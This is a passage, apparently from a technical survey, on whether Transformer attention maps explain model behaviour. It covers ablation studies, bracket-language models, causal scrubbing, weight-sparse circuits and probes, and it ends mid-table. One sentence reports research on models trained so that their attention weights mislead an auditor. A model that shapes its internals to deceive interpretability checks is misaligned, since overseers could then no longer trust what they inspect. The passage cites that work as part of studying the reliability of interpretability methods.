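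Serrano and Smith found that erasing the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. But in the vast majority of cases it did not change the model's decision, even in models that typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Several sentences may have supported the same answer, so they also erased weights one after another, starting with the largest, until the decision changed. This often took fewer erasures than a random order. But in 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, an order based on gradients took even fewer for over half of the test texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

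### The demand for a trainable alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had found their alternative weights. A model computes its attention for every text with the same parameters, which it learns together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any one model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it unsurprising that so many alternatives existed, since the classifier reduces each film review, 179 words long on average, to a single number. Jain and Wallace had themselves acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternatives.

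Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. On two news datasets, making the weights uniform lowered the F1 score only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets, because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains its decisions. They also trained eight models from different random starting points. For texts about patients without diabetes, attention varied so much between these models that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

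They then trained complete models to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They found such models, but the attention in them differed less from the original's than the weights Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested the weights by giving them to a simpler network that processed each word on its own. If two sets of weights are equally good explanations, they should be equally useful to this network. The table gives F1 scores.

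| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
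| Word-by-word network, weights from the trained alternative | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simpler network more than its own learned weights did, so the LSTM's weights contained information about which words matter. The alternative weights were worse than uniform ones for both kinds of film review but worked as well as the originals for anaemia, so the test doesn't reject every alternative.

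Later work complicated both positions. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a model trained to copy another's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which pushes it towards similar attention. The difficulty of finding a model with very different attention is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes models trained to produce attention weights that could mislead an auditor. This shows that a real, trainable model can have misleading attention, at least when someone sets out to produce it.

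### What carries over to Transformers

The general warning also applies to Transformers, since Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same output, at least on long enough strings.

Jain and Wallace's finding that it is easy to find alternative attention weights that give the same prediction applies less well to small Transformers trained on bracket languages. Many sets of weights can give the same yes-or-no decision about a long review, but the next closing bracket depends on one earlier bracket, and there may be 20 types to choose from. If each vector entering the second layer mostly describes its own bracket, moving a concentrated weight to a bracket of another type should usually change the prediction. Such a model resembles Jain and Wallace's word-by-word network more than their LSTM. A deeper Transformer is closer to the LSTM, because its upper layers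 receive vectors that already combine many tokens.

The recurrent classifiers passed all the information they used through one weighted average, but a Transformer has several heads and a residual connection in every layer. If changing the attention weights leaves a Transformer's output unchanged, those weights may have been unimportant, or the same information may have reached the output by another route.

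Wen and colleagues' bracket experiments meet Wiegreffe and Pinter's main requirement because each attention map came from a separately trained model that used one set of parameters for all strings.

### Different definitions of an important head

Many researchers have tested whole heads instead of single weights. Their results can seem contradictory because "important" has meant different things.

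Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set a head's output to zero and kept the rest of the trained model fixed. If $L$ is the model's loss and $\theta$ its other parameters, the importance of head $h$ in this sense is the increase

$$I_h = L_{-h}(\theta) - L(\theta).$$

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes tests of BERT's 144 heads on several tasks, which found that most heads contributed very little. The heads with the largest average attention weights did not necessarily matter most.

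Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, disabled a head by making its attention uniform. The head still passes on information, but it weights all tokens equally. This tests the attention pattern, whereas setting the head's output to zero tests the whole head.

The two methods would give opposite results for the second layer of a bracket model with fixed uniform attention. Kovaleva's method would change nothing, so it would score the head as unimportant. Michel's would remove the model's only information about which brackets are still open. Both results would be correct, because the head is essential but its attention is not selective.

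Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let the rest of the model adapt. They gave each head a gate $g_h$ that training could close, and added a penalty for open gates. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,g}\ L(\theta, g) + \lambda \sum_h g_h.$$

This selects a set of heads that work well together. For one head, the corresponding measure of importance is the loss that remains after the other parameters have adjusted:

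$$J_h = \min_{\theta'} L_{-h}(\theta') - L(\theta).$$

Since the model could keep its old parameters, $J_h$ cannot be larger than $I_h$ on the training data. A head may be important in the trained model and still be easy to replace.

Redundancy can produce the opposite disagreement. Suppose two heads each raise the correct closing bracket's score by 3 relative to the wrong one, and the rest of the model lowers it by 1. With both heads, the correct bracket leads by 5. Removing either one leaves a lead of 2, so the prediction stays correct and neither head seems important. Removing both puts the wrong bracket ahead by 1. A pruning method would probably keep one of the two heads, and which one might depend on chance.

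The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. Setting the output to zero may give later layers a value they have never received. Using its average over a dataset reduces this problem, although the average may not resemble the output for any particular string. A drop in accuracy could therefore come partly from the unfamiliar replacement.

### Simplifying the attention of a bracket model

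Researchers can also replace a head's attention with a simpler version based on their explanation of it. If the explanation is right, the model should behave as before, even on strings they didn't use to form it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on bracket languages in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers with one head per layer on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The vectors had 32 entries, the smallest size that consistently gave over 99% accuracy on new strings from the same distribution. They scored only closing brackets at least ten positions from their match, which excludes easy cases with a nearby match.

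The trained attention resembled the two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues. The first layer attended broadly, with extra weight on the start token, and its value vectors separated opening from closing brackets. These vectors also contained each bracket's type and position, although counting depth requires neither. The second layer gave its largest weight to the last unclosed bracket. Wen and colleagues rarely saw this pattern in their one-head models, but having a single head does not by itself prevent it. The larger number of bracket types or the deeper nesting here may have encouraged the pattern.

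Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- Fewer dimensions: they collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, found the directions in which these vectors were largest with a singular value decomposition, and kept only the first few.
- Clusters: they grouped similar queries and similar keys, then replaced each vector with the centre of its group.
- One position: they put all the weight on the position with the highest score.

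With $V_k$ holding the first $k$ directions, the reduced attention scores, before the usual scaling, are

$$\tilde s_{ij} = (V_k V_k^\top q_i)\cdot(V_k V_k^\top k_j).$$

The rest of the model stayed the same. Friedman and colleagues measured how far the new attention diverged from the old and how often the two versions predicted the same bracket. They averaged the results over three training runs.

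| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | With fewer dimensions or clusters | With all weight on one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangement of opening and closing brackets, new types | Perfect | Close match | Close match |
| New arrangement | Nearly perfect | Considerably worse match | Close match |
| Nesting deeper than in training, up to 20 | About 75% | Worse match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

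With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which still made almost no mistakes. A researcher who tested only familiar arrangements might therefore have wrongly concluded that the other 28 dimensions were irrelevant.

The queries and keys strongly encoded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. When the simplified models attended to a different position from the original model, it was usually an even number of places away. This suggests that they kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some information about exact depth.

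For example, suppose the key for a bracket at depth 2 is $(20, 2)$ and the key for one at depth 4 is $(20, -2)$, while keys at odd depths start with $-20$. The first entry accounts for 99% of the vectors' squared length. A query of $(20, 2)$ gives the two keys scores of 404 and 396, so the first gets about 3,000 times the weight of the second. If the researcher keeps only the first entry, both scores are 400 and the weights are equal. This does no harm in strings that never reach depth 4, but it can make the model fail on strings that do.

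The simplified attention also understated the model's ability to handle new depths. With eight dimensions, it failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. At shallower depths, the two versions made similar mistakes, often attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. Friedman and colleagues had chosen the directions from strings no deeper than 10, and their plots suggest that the model may use additional directions for deeper brackets.

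Putting all the weight on the highest-scoring position, by contrast, left predictions almost unchanged on familiar and new arrangements, so at those depths that position supplied nearly everything the model needed from the second layer. This supports the stack-like reading much better than a heat map could. At greater depths, however, the original model sometimes gave its largest weight to the correct bracket and still predicted the wrong one, because too much weight went to other positions. A score based only on the largest weight would have missed this problem. Removing the smaller weights corrected some of these errors.

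The familiar strings were short, which complicates the comparison with new arrangements. None had more than 30 symbols, including the start and end tokens, while most training strings were much longer. Friedman and colleagues also tested a fresh sample from the training distribution. Nearly all its strings had new arrangements, since even 14 pairs of brackets can form 2,674,440 of them, and the results nearly matched those for long strings with new arrangements. The simplified models therefore performed poorly even on ordinary new strings, and the familiar set was unusually easy. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, because the simplifications also caused errors on new arrangements of up to 32 symbols.

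Friedman and colleagues trained Transformers with four layers and four heads per layer on Java code, then simplified one head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, which the researchers suggest is because the surrounding code often reveals the type of bracket. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest for words that had occurred earlier in the same function. Reducing one head to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head appeared to help the model copy earlier text, which requires it to find a precise position.

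### Encouraging or suppressing syntactic attention during training

Intervening on a trained model cannot show what the model needed in order to learn. Removing a head may also do damage because it has become entangled with others, even though the model no longer relies on the structure in its attention map. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) therefore changed attention while BERT was learning from books and Wikipedia.

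They used an automatic parser to find which words in each sentence were grammatically linked. For every linked pair $i$ and $j$, they took the largest attention weight in each direction across all heads and layers:

$$\gamma_{ij} = \max_{h,l} A_{ij}^{(h,l)} + \max_{h,l} A_{ji}^{(h,l)}.$$

They added the sum of these values to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{linked } i,j} \gamma_{ij}.$$

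A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative one rewards it.

Without this extra term, attention to grammatical neighbours rose abruptly during training. Soon afterwards, accuracy began to rise on BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers a grammatical sentence such as "These patients do respect themselves" to the same sentence with "himself". Both changes happened while the loss was falling steeply.

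The table compares training conditions, with three runs of each. Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP.

| Attention between linked words | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Encouraged | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

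Suppressing syntactic attention reduced grammatical accuracy and prevented the usual sudden rise in accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. That is a little too strong, because the suppressed models stayed above chance. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because there were only three runs per condition and both gaps in BLiMP accuracy are slightly under two standard errors.

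Encouraging syntactic attention did not clearly improve the model's grammar and made it much worse at predicting words. Its average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, fell from 0.74 to 0.59 at 100,000 steps. A more tree-like attention map is therefore not a sign of a better model. Across 25 ordinary training runs of BERT, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how well attention matched the syntax trees and how well the model did on grammar. A model may need some syntactic attention but gain nothing from more, which would reconcile these results with the effect of suppressing it.

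The timing of the suppression also mattered. Suppressing syntactic attention for the first 3,000 steps made it rise earlier and by more, although the small improvement in loss had disappeared by 300,000 steps. Much longer suppression prevented the rise even after the penalty ended. Results were worst when the penalty was removed at around 6,000 steps, while the suppressed model was undergoing a different rapid change. Chen and colleagues argue that it was learning an alternative strategy based on more distant context.

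It is harder to say what the penalty removed. Grammatically linked words are often close together and related in meaning, so the penalty also discourages attention to useful neighbours. The suppressed models attended less to nearby words, and Chen and colleagues accept that the cause might be something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than the attention itself. Penalising attention between unlinked words at the same distances would help to distinguish these explanations. The penalty applies only to the attention weights, so a model could partly compensate by giving linked words longer value vectors.

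### What a test on brackets would have to control

A bracket language allows much tighter controls than English. For example, after the prefix `()[][[]`, a stack-like head should attend to the last unclosed bracket, which is the square one at position 5. The round opening bracket at position 1 and the square one at position 3 had the same depth but are already closed.

If the head determines which bracket the model closes, moving its attention weight from position 5 to position 1 should change the predicted closing bracket from square to round. Moving the same amount to position 3 should leave the prediction square. If both changes disrupt the prediction, the model is probably reacting to any unusual attention. The test should also include prefixes such as `[]()[[]`, where the round and square pairs are swapped, so that distance cannot explain the difference.

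The value vectors need a separate test. The experimenter can keep the attention weights fixed and replace the value vector at position 5 with one from a round bracket at the same depth. If the model then predicts a round bracket, the type information came through that vector. When attention is nearly uniform, there is no concentrated weight to move, so replacing value vectors may be the only informative test.

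Erasing one position at a time can be misleading in such a model. Take the uniform-attention construction of Wen and colleagues after `()[[]`. Let $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf c$ be the value vectors of the round and square opening brackets at depth 1, and $\mathbf d$ that of the square one at depth 2. With the start token's value of zero, the head's output is

$$\tfrac16(\mathbf 0 + \mathbf a - \mathbf a + \mathbf c + \mathbf d - \mathbf d) = \tfrac16\,\mathbf c.$$

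Erasing the round closing bracket at position 2 and rescaling gives $\tfrac15(\mathbf a + \mathbf c)$. The output now indicates two unclosed brackets at depth 1, one round and one square, so the prediction may change even though position 2 does not affect the right answer. Erasing positions 1 and 2 together gives $\tfrac14\,\mathbf c$, which LayerNorm rescales to the original vector. The experimenter therefore has to remove or replace matched brackets together, or the test will create inputs that no valid string could produce.

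Other heads may carry the same information, so experimenters should test several heads at once as well as one head alone. They should also include test strings with new arrangements and greater depths, and repeat the test on models trained from different random starting points. Causal scrubbing extends this kind of control from one head to a whole model by replacing internal vectors with ones from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis.

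## Reverse-engineering whole bracket-checking models

Tests on one head can show whether a model needs it, but not how the head's output leads to the model's answer. For that, researchers have to trace the whole computation, including the value vectors and feed-forward networks that an attention map leaves out. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, traces the computation of a small Transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced.

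Classifiers of this kind are now used in teaching. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* lists one among ARENA's interpretability exercises, and the course notes *Small models* include a section on the "total elevation circuit", the part of the model that compares the total numbers of opening and closing brackets.

### How the classifier checks a string

The model has three layers with two heads each, and handles strings of up to 40 brackets of a single type. It has no causal mask, and it gives its answer at a start token. It was right on 99.99% of random strings.

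With one bracket type, counting is enough to tell whether a string is balanced. It must have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and its depth must never go below zero. The string `())(()` has equal numbers but fails the depth test. The researchers concluded that the model makes both checks, working from right to left, probably because it gives its answer at the left end.

Instead of the depth itself, the model tracks a proportion. Let $p_i$ be the share of opening brackets among all the brackets from position $i$ to the end:

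$$p_i = \frac{\#\text{open}(w_{i:n})}{n-i+1}.$$

The totals match if $p_1 = \tfrac12$. The depth test passes if $p_i \le \tfrac12$ at every position, because no suffix of a balanced string has more opening than closing brackets.

| Position $i$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_i$ for `(())()` | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $p_i$ for `())(()` | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |

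The lower string fails at position 4, since two of its last three brackets are opening ones.

In the researchers' account, a head in the first layer computes these proportions. The feed-forward networks of the first two layers turn them into yes-or-no results for two tests, one of the totals at position 1 and one of the depth at every position. One head in the second layer and one in the third then copy the totals result to the start token, while the other third-layer head collects the depth results. The model accepts the string only if it passes both tests.

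### Counting with a nearly flat map

The counting head's attention map gives little hint of what the head does. At each opening bracket, the head spreads its weight roughly evenly over that position and all later ones, whichever brackets they hold. The counting depends on the value vectors. After multiplication by $W_O$, the vectors for opening brackets all point in nearly the same direction, wherever they are in the string. Those for closing brackets point almost exactly the opposite way, with a cosine similarity of −0.995. If they were exact opposites of equal length, with $v$ for an opening bracket, the head's output would be

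$$h_i = p_i\,v + (1-p_i)(-v) = (2p_i - 1)\,v.$$

The output is zero when the remaining brackets include as many opening as closing brackets, and it points along $v$ when they include more opening brackets. At position 4 of `())(()`, it would be $\tfrac13 v$.

The analysis covers only the rows at opening brackets. These are the rows that matter because, when a string is read from right to left, opening brackets can first outnumber closing ones only at an opening bracket, and the leftmost bracket of a balanced string is always an opening bracket.

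Wen and colleagues proved that uniform attention is enough to parse brackets. In the Redwood classifier, training could have produced any attention pattern, but the attention still became nearly uniform where the model counts brackets.

The third-layer head that collects the depth results has a map that is easier to read, because the head tends to attend to positions where the depth test fails. This head resembles the hierarchical heads that Li and colleagues found in their bracket classifiers. Its map shows only where the failures are. The first-layer head, whose map is nearly flat, does the averaging that detects them.

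### Testing the account with causal scrubbing

Researchers build an account like this from patterns they have noticed, so it can sound right and still be wrong. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research describes as a form of resampling ablation, tests the account by replacing components' outputs with their outputs on other strings. If a component's output is thought to matter only because it carries one property of the string, the replacement can come from any string with the same property. For components thought to be irrelevant, it can come from any string. These replacements should preserve the model's behaviour if the account is right.

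Suppose the reference string is `())(()`, and the hypothesis is that two heads report whether the totals match and a third reports whether the depth test passes. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each of the two totals heads, pick a random string with equal totals and use the head's output on that string.
2. For the depth head, pick a random string that fails the depth test and use the output on that one.
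3. Run everything else that feeds the final answer on an unrelated random string.
4. Compare the model's answer with the correct one for the reference string, "unbalanced".

No part of the model has to process the reference string itself. Repeating this many times gives an average loss, which the researchers converted to a percentage:

$$\text{recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{random}}}.$$

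Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the model's answers come from randomly chosen strings. These are the main results, each from 2,000 scrubbed inputs, with a constant guess added for comparison:

| What the hypothesis claims | Loss | Recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matters (original model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing matters (random answers) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
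| Three heads check the totals and the depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The totals heads also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with the source of the totals result | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Depth results computed separately at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with corrected attention weights | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Full account of totals and depth | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
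| Constant guess: 26% chance of balanced | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |

### Where the first account was incomplete

The simplest hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss, but one of the totals heads also flagged strings such as `)(()`, which have equal totals but begin with a closing bracket. Adding a check on the first bracket raised the score to 93% and halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. A slightly wrong property can score well if it usually agrees with the right one, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing.

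A closer look at the attention map led to another correction. The counting head gives some weight to brackets before position $i$, and the idealised flat pattern leaves this out. If that share is $b_i$, the head actually computes something closer to

$$p_i^{\text{adj}} = b_i\,p_{\text{before}} + (1-b_i)\,p_i,$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ is the proportion of opening brackets before position $i$. Take the string `)))))(`, whose last bracket opens and never closes. The exact proportion there is 1, a clear failure. If the head put 60% of its weight on the five closing brackets, the adjusted proportion would be only 0.4, and the depth test would miss the failure.

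The model can still reject this string because its totals don't match. The researchers proved that whenever the totals do match, the exact and adjusted tests agree at every position. The algorithm therefore works despite the head's imperfect attention, but an accurate description of the head has to include that imperfection. Using the adjusted proportion raised the score for the position-by-position hypothesis from 77% to 84%.

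Under that hypothesis, the depth head depends on only one yes-or-no result from each position, so the test draws a separate random string for each of up to 40 positions. A false alarm at a single position can make the model reject a balanced string. Before the correction, the average loss on balanced strings was 3.61.

### What the percentages mean

The constant guess in the table is a useful check on these scores. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.57, which is less than half the loss of the full account and corresponds to 87% recovered. A member of the team later agreed that the original table should have included this comparison.

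The account still captures a good deal, since the fully scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is so high because it makes confident mistakes, which increase the loss sharply. The team member expected rescaling the model's confidence to bring the loss well below that of a constant guess, but reported no test of this.

Other results show that the percentage can be insensitive. One hypothesis about the source of the totals result was that the totals heads depend on the counting head's output at the first bracket. Testing this recovered 88%, but replacing that output with one from a random string still recovered 84%. The score can also rise for bad reasons. When the researchers split each position's input into parts and drew these from different strings, the score rose from 77% to 84% because the mixing diluted the signals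 that had caused false alarms. They rejected this improvement and proposed letting an adversary choose which parts to draw together.

In a later comment on *Causal scrubbing*, one contributor wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret its scores. The scores are most useful for comparing two versions of an account, as with the first bracket and the adjusted attention. They also apply only to random strings, because the researchers left out adversarial strings, on which the model struggled.

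### A bracket counter in a weight-sparse model

Ordinary models are hard to reverse-engineer largely because each component has many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code, so the brackets in this study belong to lists in programs, not to a formal language.

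For each of 20 small tasks, the team searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform the task with all other components fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on code. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

One of the tasks is to decide whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`, which depends on whether it is nested. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit with three stages:

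- Detection: the token vector for `[` activates a value channel, a single entry in a head's value vector, that marks opening brackets.
- Averaging: a head in layer 2 has queries close to zero and nearly constant keys, so it attends uniformly. Its output is the average of the marker over the context, which serves as a measure of depth.
- Threshold: a head in layer 4 uses this measure as its query. In a flat list, an attention sink takes almost all its weight. In a nested list, the query is strong enough to overcome the sink, and the head's output favours `]]`.

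The softmax provides the threshold. With a single ordinary token that has a score of $z$ and a sink that has a score of $s$, the token's weight is

$$\frac{e^z}{e^z + e^s} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s-z}}.$$

If $s$ is 10, a score of 4 gives the token a weight of 0.002, and a score of 16 gives it 0.998. A moderate change in depth can therefore turn the head on or off.

Rescaling the row to exclude the sink would hide this mechanism, because the total weight outside the sink encodes the answer. The layer-2 head would also look uninteresting on a heat map, and as in the Redwood classifier, a head with flat attention does the counting.

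### Errors that the circuit predicted

A circuit diagram is more convincing if it predicts mistakes that nobody has seen yet. Gao and colleagues derived two such predictions. One was that an unmatched `[` earlier in the file should make the model treat a flat list as nested, because the averaging head does not check which list a bracket belongs to. When they put an unmatched `[` in a code comment, the model closed the flat list with `]]`.

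The other prediction is that the depth signal should drop below the threshold in a long enough nested list, because the signal is an average instead of a sum. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.20, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.10 from one opening bracket in 10 tokens. The unpruned model wrongly chose `]` on long nested lists, and its errors followed the strength of the depth signal. The two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues avoids this problem by storing a second number, which lets LayerNorm cancel the effect of length.

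Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. This suggests they may also count by averaging, although any mechanism whose signal weakens with length would fail similarly.

The evidence is stronger than a resemblance between an attention map and a theory, but the bracket circuit is larger than it looks in the diagram. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The simplified description also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections, and Gao and colleagues merged some redundant parts by hand. They chose circuits to interpret that seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. They also consider some version of causal scrubbing necessary for full confidence, because fixing components at their averages is an imperfect test.

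The same study's circuit for closing quotation marks has an attention pattern that is easier to read. One neuron detects any opening quote, and another records whether it is single or double. A later head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value, so it attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. A stack-like bracket head works similarly but also has to track nesting.

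Larger language models may not rely on a single circuit. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined bracket errors in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found many heads and neurons that make predictions independently. Some promote the correct token on a wide range of inputs, while others are unreliable, and errors occur when the unreliable ones dominate. So a model could get the answer wrong even if one of its heads tracks the brackets correctly.

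### Models built to be readable

Barez and colleagues classify both weight-sparse training and training that makes attention sparse as interpretability by design. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they do not expect such models to match frontier models.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restrict the model's operations instead. The input consists of discrete variables, such as a token and its position. Each attention layer reads a fixed set of variables, applies a learned rule and writes the result to a new variable with its own place in the model's vectors. A rule might be "attend to the previous position and copy its token". After training, a discrete program describes the whole model.

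In such a model, the rule that produces an attention map is part of the program, which prevents the usual mismatch between a map and its explanation. If a bracket model contained the rule above, a reader could see from the program that the head follows position, not nesting. For an ordinary head, researchers can establish this only by comparing it with baselines. However, the method requires a new model whose computation fits the restricted format. Friedman, Wettig and Chen set out to design a more interpretable Transformer, not to extract rules from an existing one. *Weights to Code* (2026) continues in this direction and recovers readable programs from an architecture called the Discrete Transformer.

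DuSell and Chiang (2023), in *Stack Attention*, build a stack into the attention layer. At each token, their simpler version assigns probabilities to pushing a new vector, popping the top one or leaving the stack alone. It then blends the three resulting stacks. If $V_t[1]$ is the top entry after token $t$ and $v_t$ is the new vector, then

$$V_t[1] = a_t^{\text{push}}\,v_t + a_t^{\text{none}}\,V_{t-1}[1] + a_t^{\text{pop}}\,V_{t-1}[2].$$

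For the prefix `([]`, suppose the model pushes the round bracket with probability 1 and the square one with probability 0.9, and otherwise leaves the stack unchanged. The top entry is then $0.9\,v_2 + 0.1\,v_1$, and the entry below is $0.9\,v_1$. If the closing bracket pops with probability 1, the new top entry is $0.9\,v_1$, which identifies the round bracket as the one still open. The top entry is always a weighted sum of earlier vectors, so this layer also has attention weights, but they come from stack operations rather than from queries and keys.

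A more powerful version lets the next action depend on an internal state and on symbols stored in the stack. It uses dynamic programming to combine all possible sequences of actions, so it can follow several analyses of an ambiguous string at once. A Transformer with this layer can in principle recognise any context-free language.

DuSell and Chiang trained five-layer models on five formal languages, using one of two versions of stack attention in the third layer and ordinary attention in the others. On a language with two types of bracket, the simpler version learned to push after opening brackets and pop after closing ones without being shown parse trees. It outperformed ordinary attention on every language except the most ambiguous, where the more powerful version had the best results at the training lengths. But on brackets, the more powerful version did poorly on strings longer than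 those in training. Adding a stack did not make the whole model follow a rule that works at any length, perhaps because the other four layers still used ordinary attention with position encodings.

The benefits for natural language were mixed. In the table, lower perplexity means better predictions of English text, and higher BLEU scores mean better German–English translation. The translation scores are for the largest of three model sizes.

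| Attention | Parallel running time for length $n$ | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $O(\log n)$ | 92.84 | 12.69 |
| Simple stack | $O(n)$ | 98.67 | 12.03 |
| Stack with all action sequences | $O(n^2)$ | 88.54 | 11.74 |

The more powerful version predicted English best, with slightly fewer parameters than the others, but was the worst at translation at all three sizes. It was also by far the slowest.

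### Explaining why a head attends where it does

Other researchers try to explain attention in ordinary models. Methods that trace a prediction back through a network often take the attention weights as given. Gao and colleagues object that Anthropic's attribution graphs, which link interpretable features across layers, don't fully explain the attention patterns. They credit Kamath and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, with progress on this problem through attribution scores for query-key interactions.

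The idea rests on the fact that an attention score is a product of two vectors. If the vector at each position is a sum of features, with strength $f_a(i)$ and direction $u_a$ for feature $a$ at position $i$, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\,(W_Q u_a)\cdot(W_K u_b).$$

A large term shows which property of the attending position combines with which property of the other position to produce the score.

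The table splits three scores at position 5 of `(()[])` in Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction into their parts. It illustrates what such a breakdown could reveal about brackets.

| Source of the score | Position 1, `(` | Position 3, `)` | Position 5, `]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same depth | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Later position | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Opening bracket | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 82.17 | 80.50 | 80.83 |

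All three positions match in depth, so the preference for opening brackets determines which one the head attends to. A head that only favoured recent brackets could produce the same attention row on some strings, but its scores would have different query-key components. Query-key attribution could therefore distinguish explanations that look the same in a heat map.

Breaking down attention scores is less useful for heads that count. In the Redwood classifier, the counting head's scores at opening brackets do not depend on which brackets are at the other positions. Breaking down those scores would show a preference for later positions but nothing about brackets, because that information enters through the value vectors. Gao and colleagues report that even for selective heads the results are usually not simple, since a model can spread one function over several heads.

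There appears to be no published test of Anthropic's method on a formal language as of October 2026. The nearest equivalent is the manual analysis of the Redwood classifier's first layer, where each attention score depends only on the two tokens and their positions. In later layers, the vectors mix information from many brackets, so researchers would have to find the features before they could break down the scores.

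## Evidence of hierarchy from outside the attention maps

Reverse-engineering a whole model, even a tiny one, takes a lot of work. There are quicker ways to test whether a Transformer has learned hierarchical structure, and most don't use attention maps. Probes test whether the hidden vectors contain grammatical information. Tree projections measure how much a phrase's vectors depend on the words around it. Generalization tests check which rule a model applies to new kinds of sentence. If attention maps are a good guide to grammar, they should agree with these measures.

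### What a probe can learn on its own

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the vectors it reads. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to separate the two. To check a probe for parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random labels. Every occurrence of "dog", for example, might get the label for adverbs. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

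$$\text{selectivity} = \text{acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{acc}_{\text{random}}.$$

The table gives results in per cent for ELMo, a recurrent language model. In the second task, the probe must find the word that governs each word. The random version attaches each word to itself, the first word or the last word in the sentence, depending only on which word it is.

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
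|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
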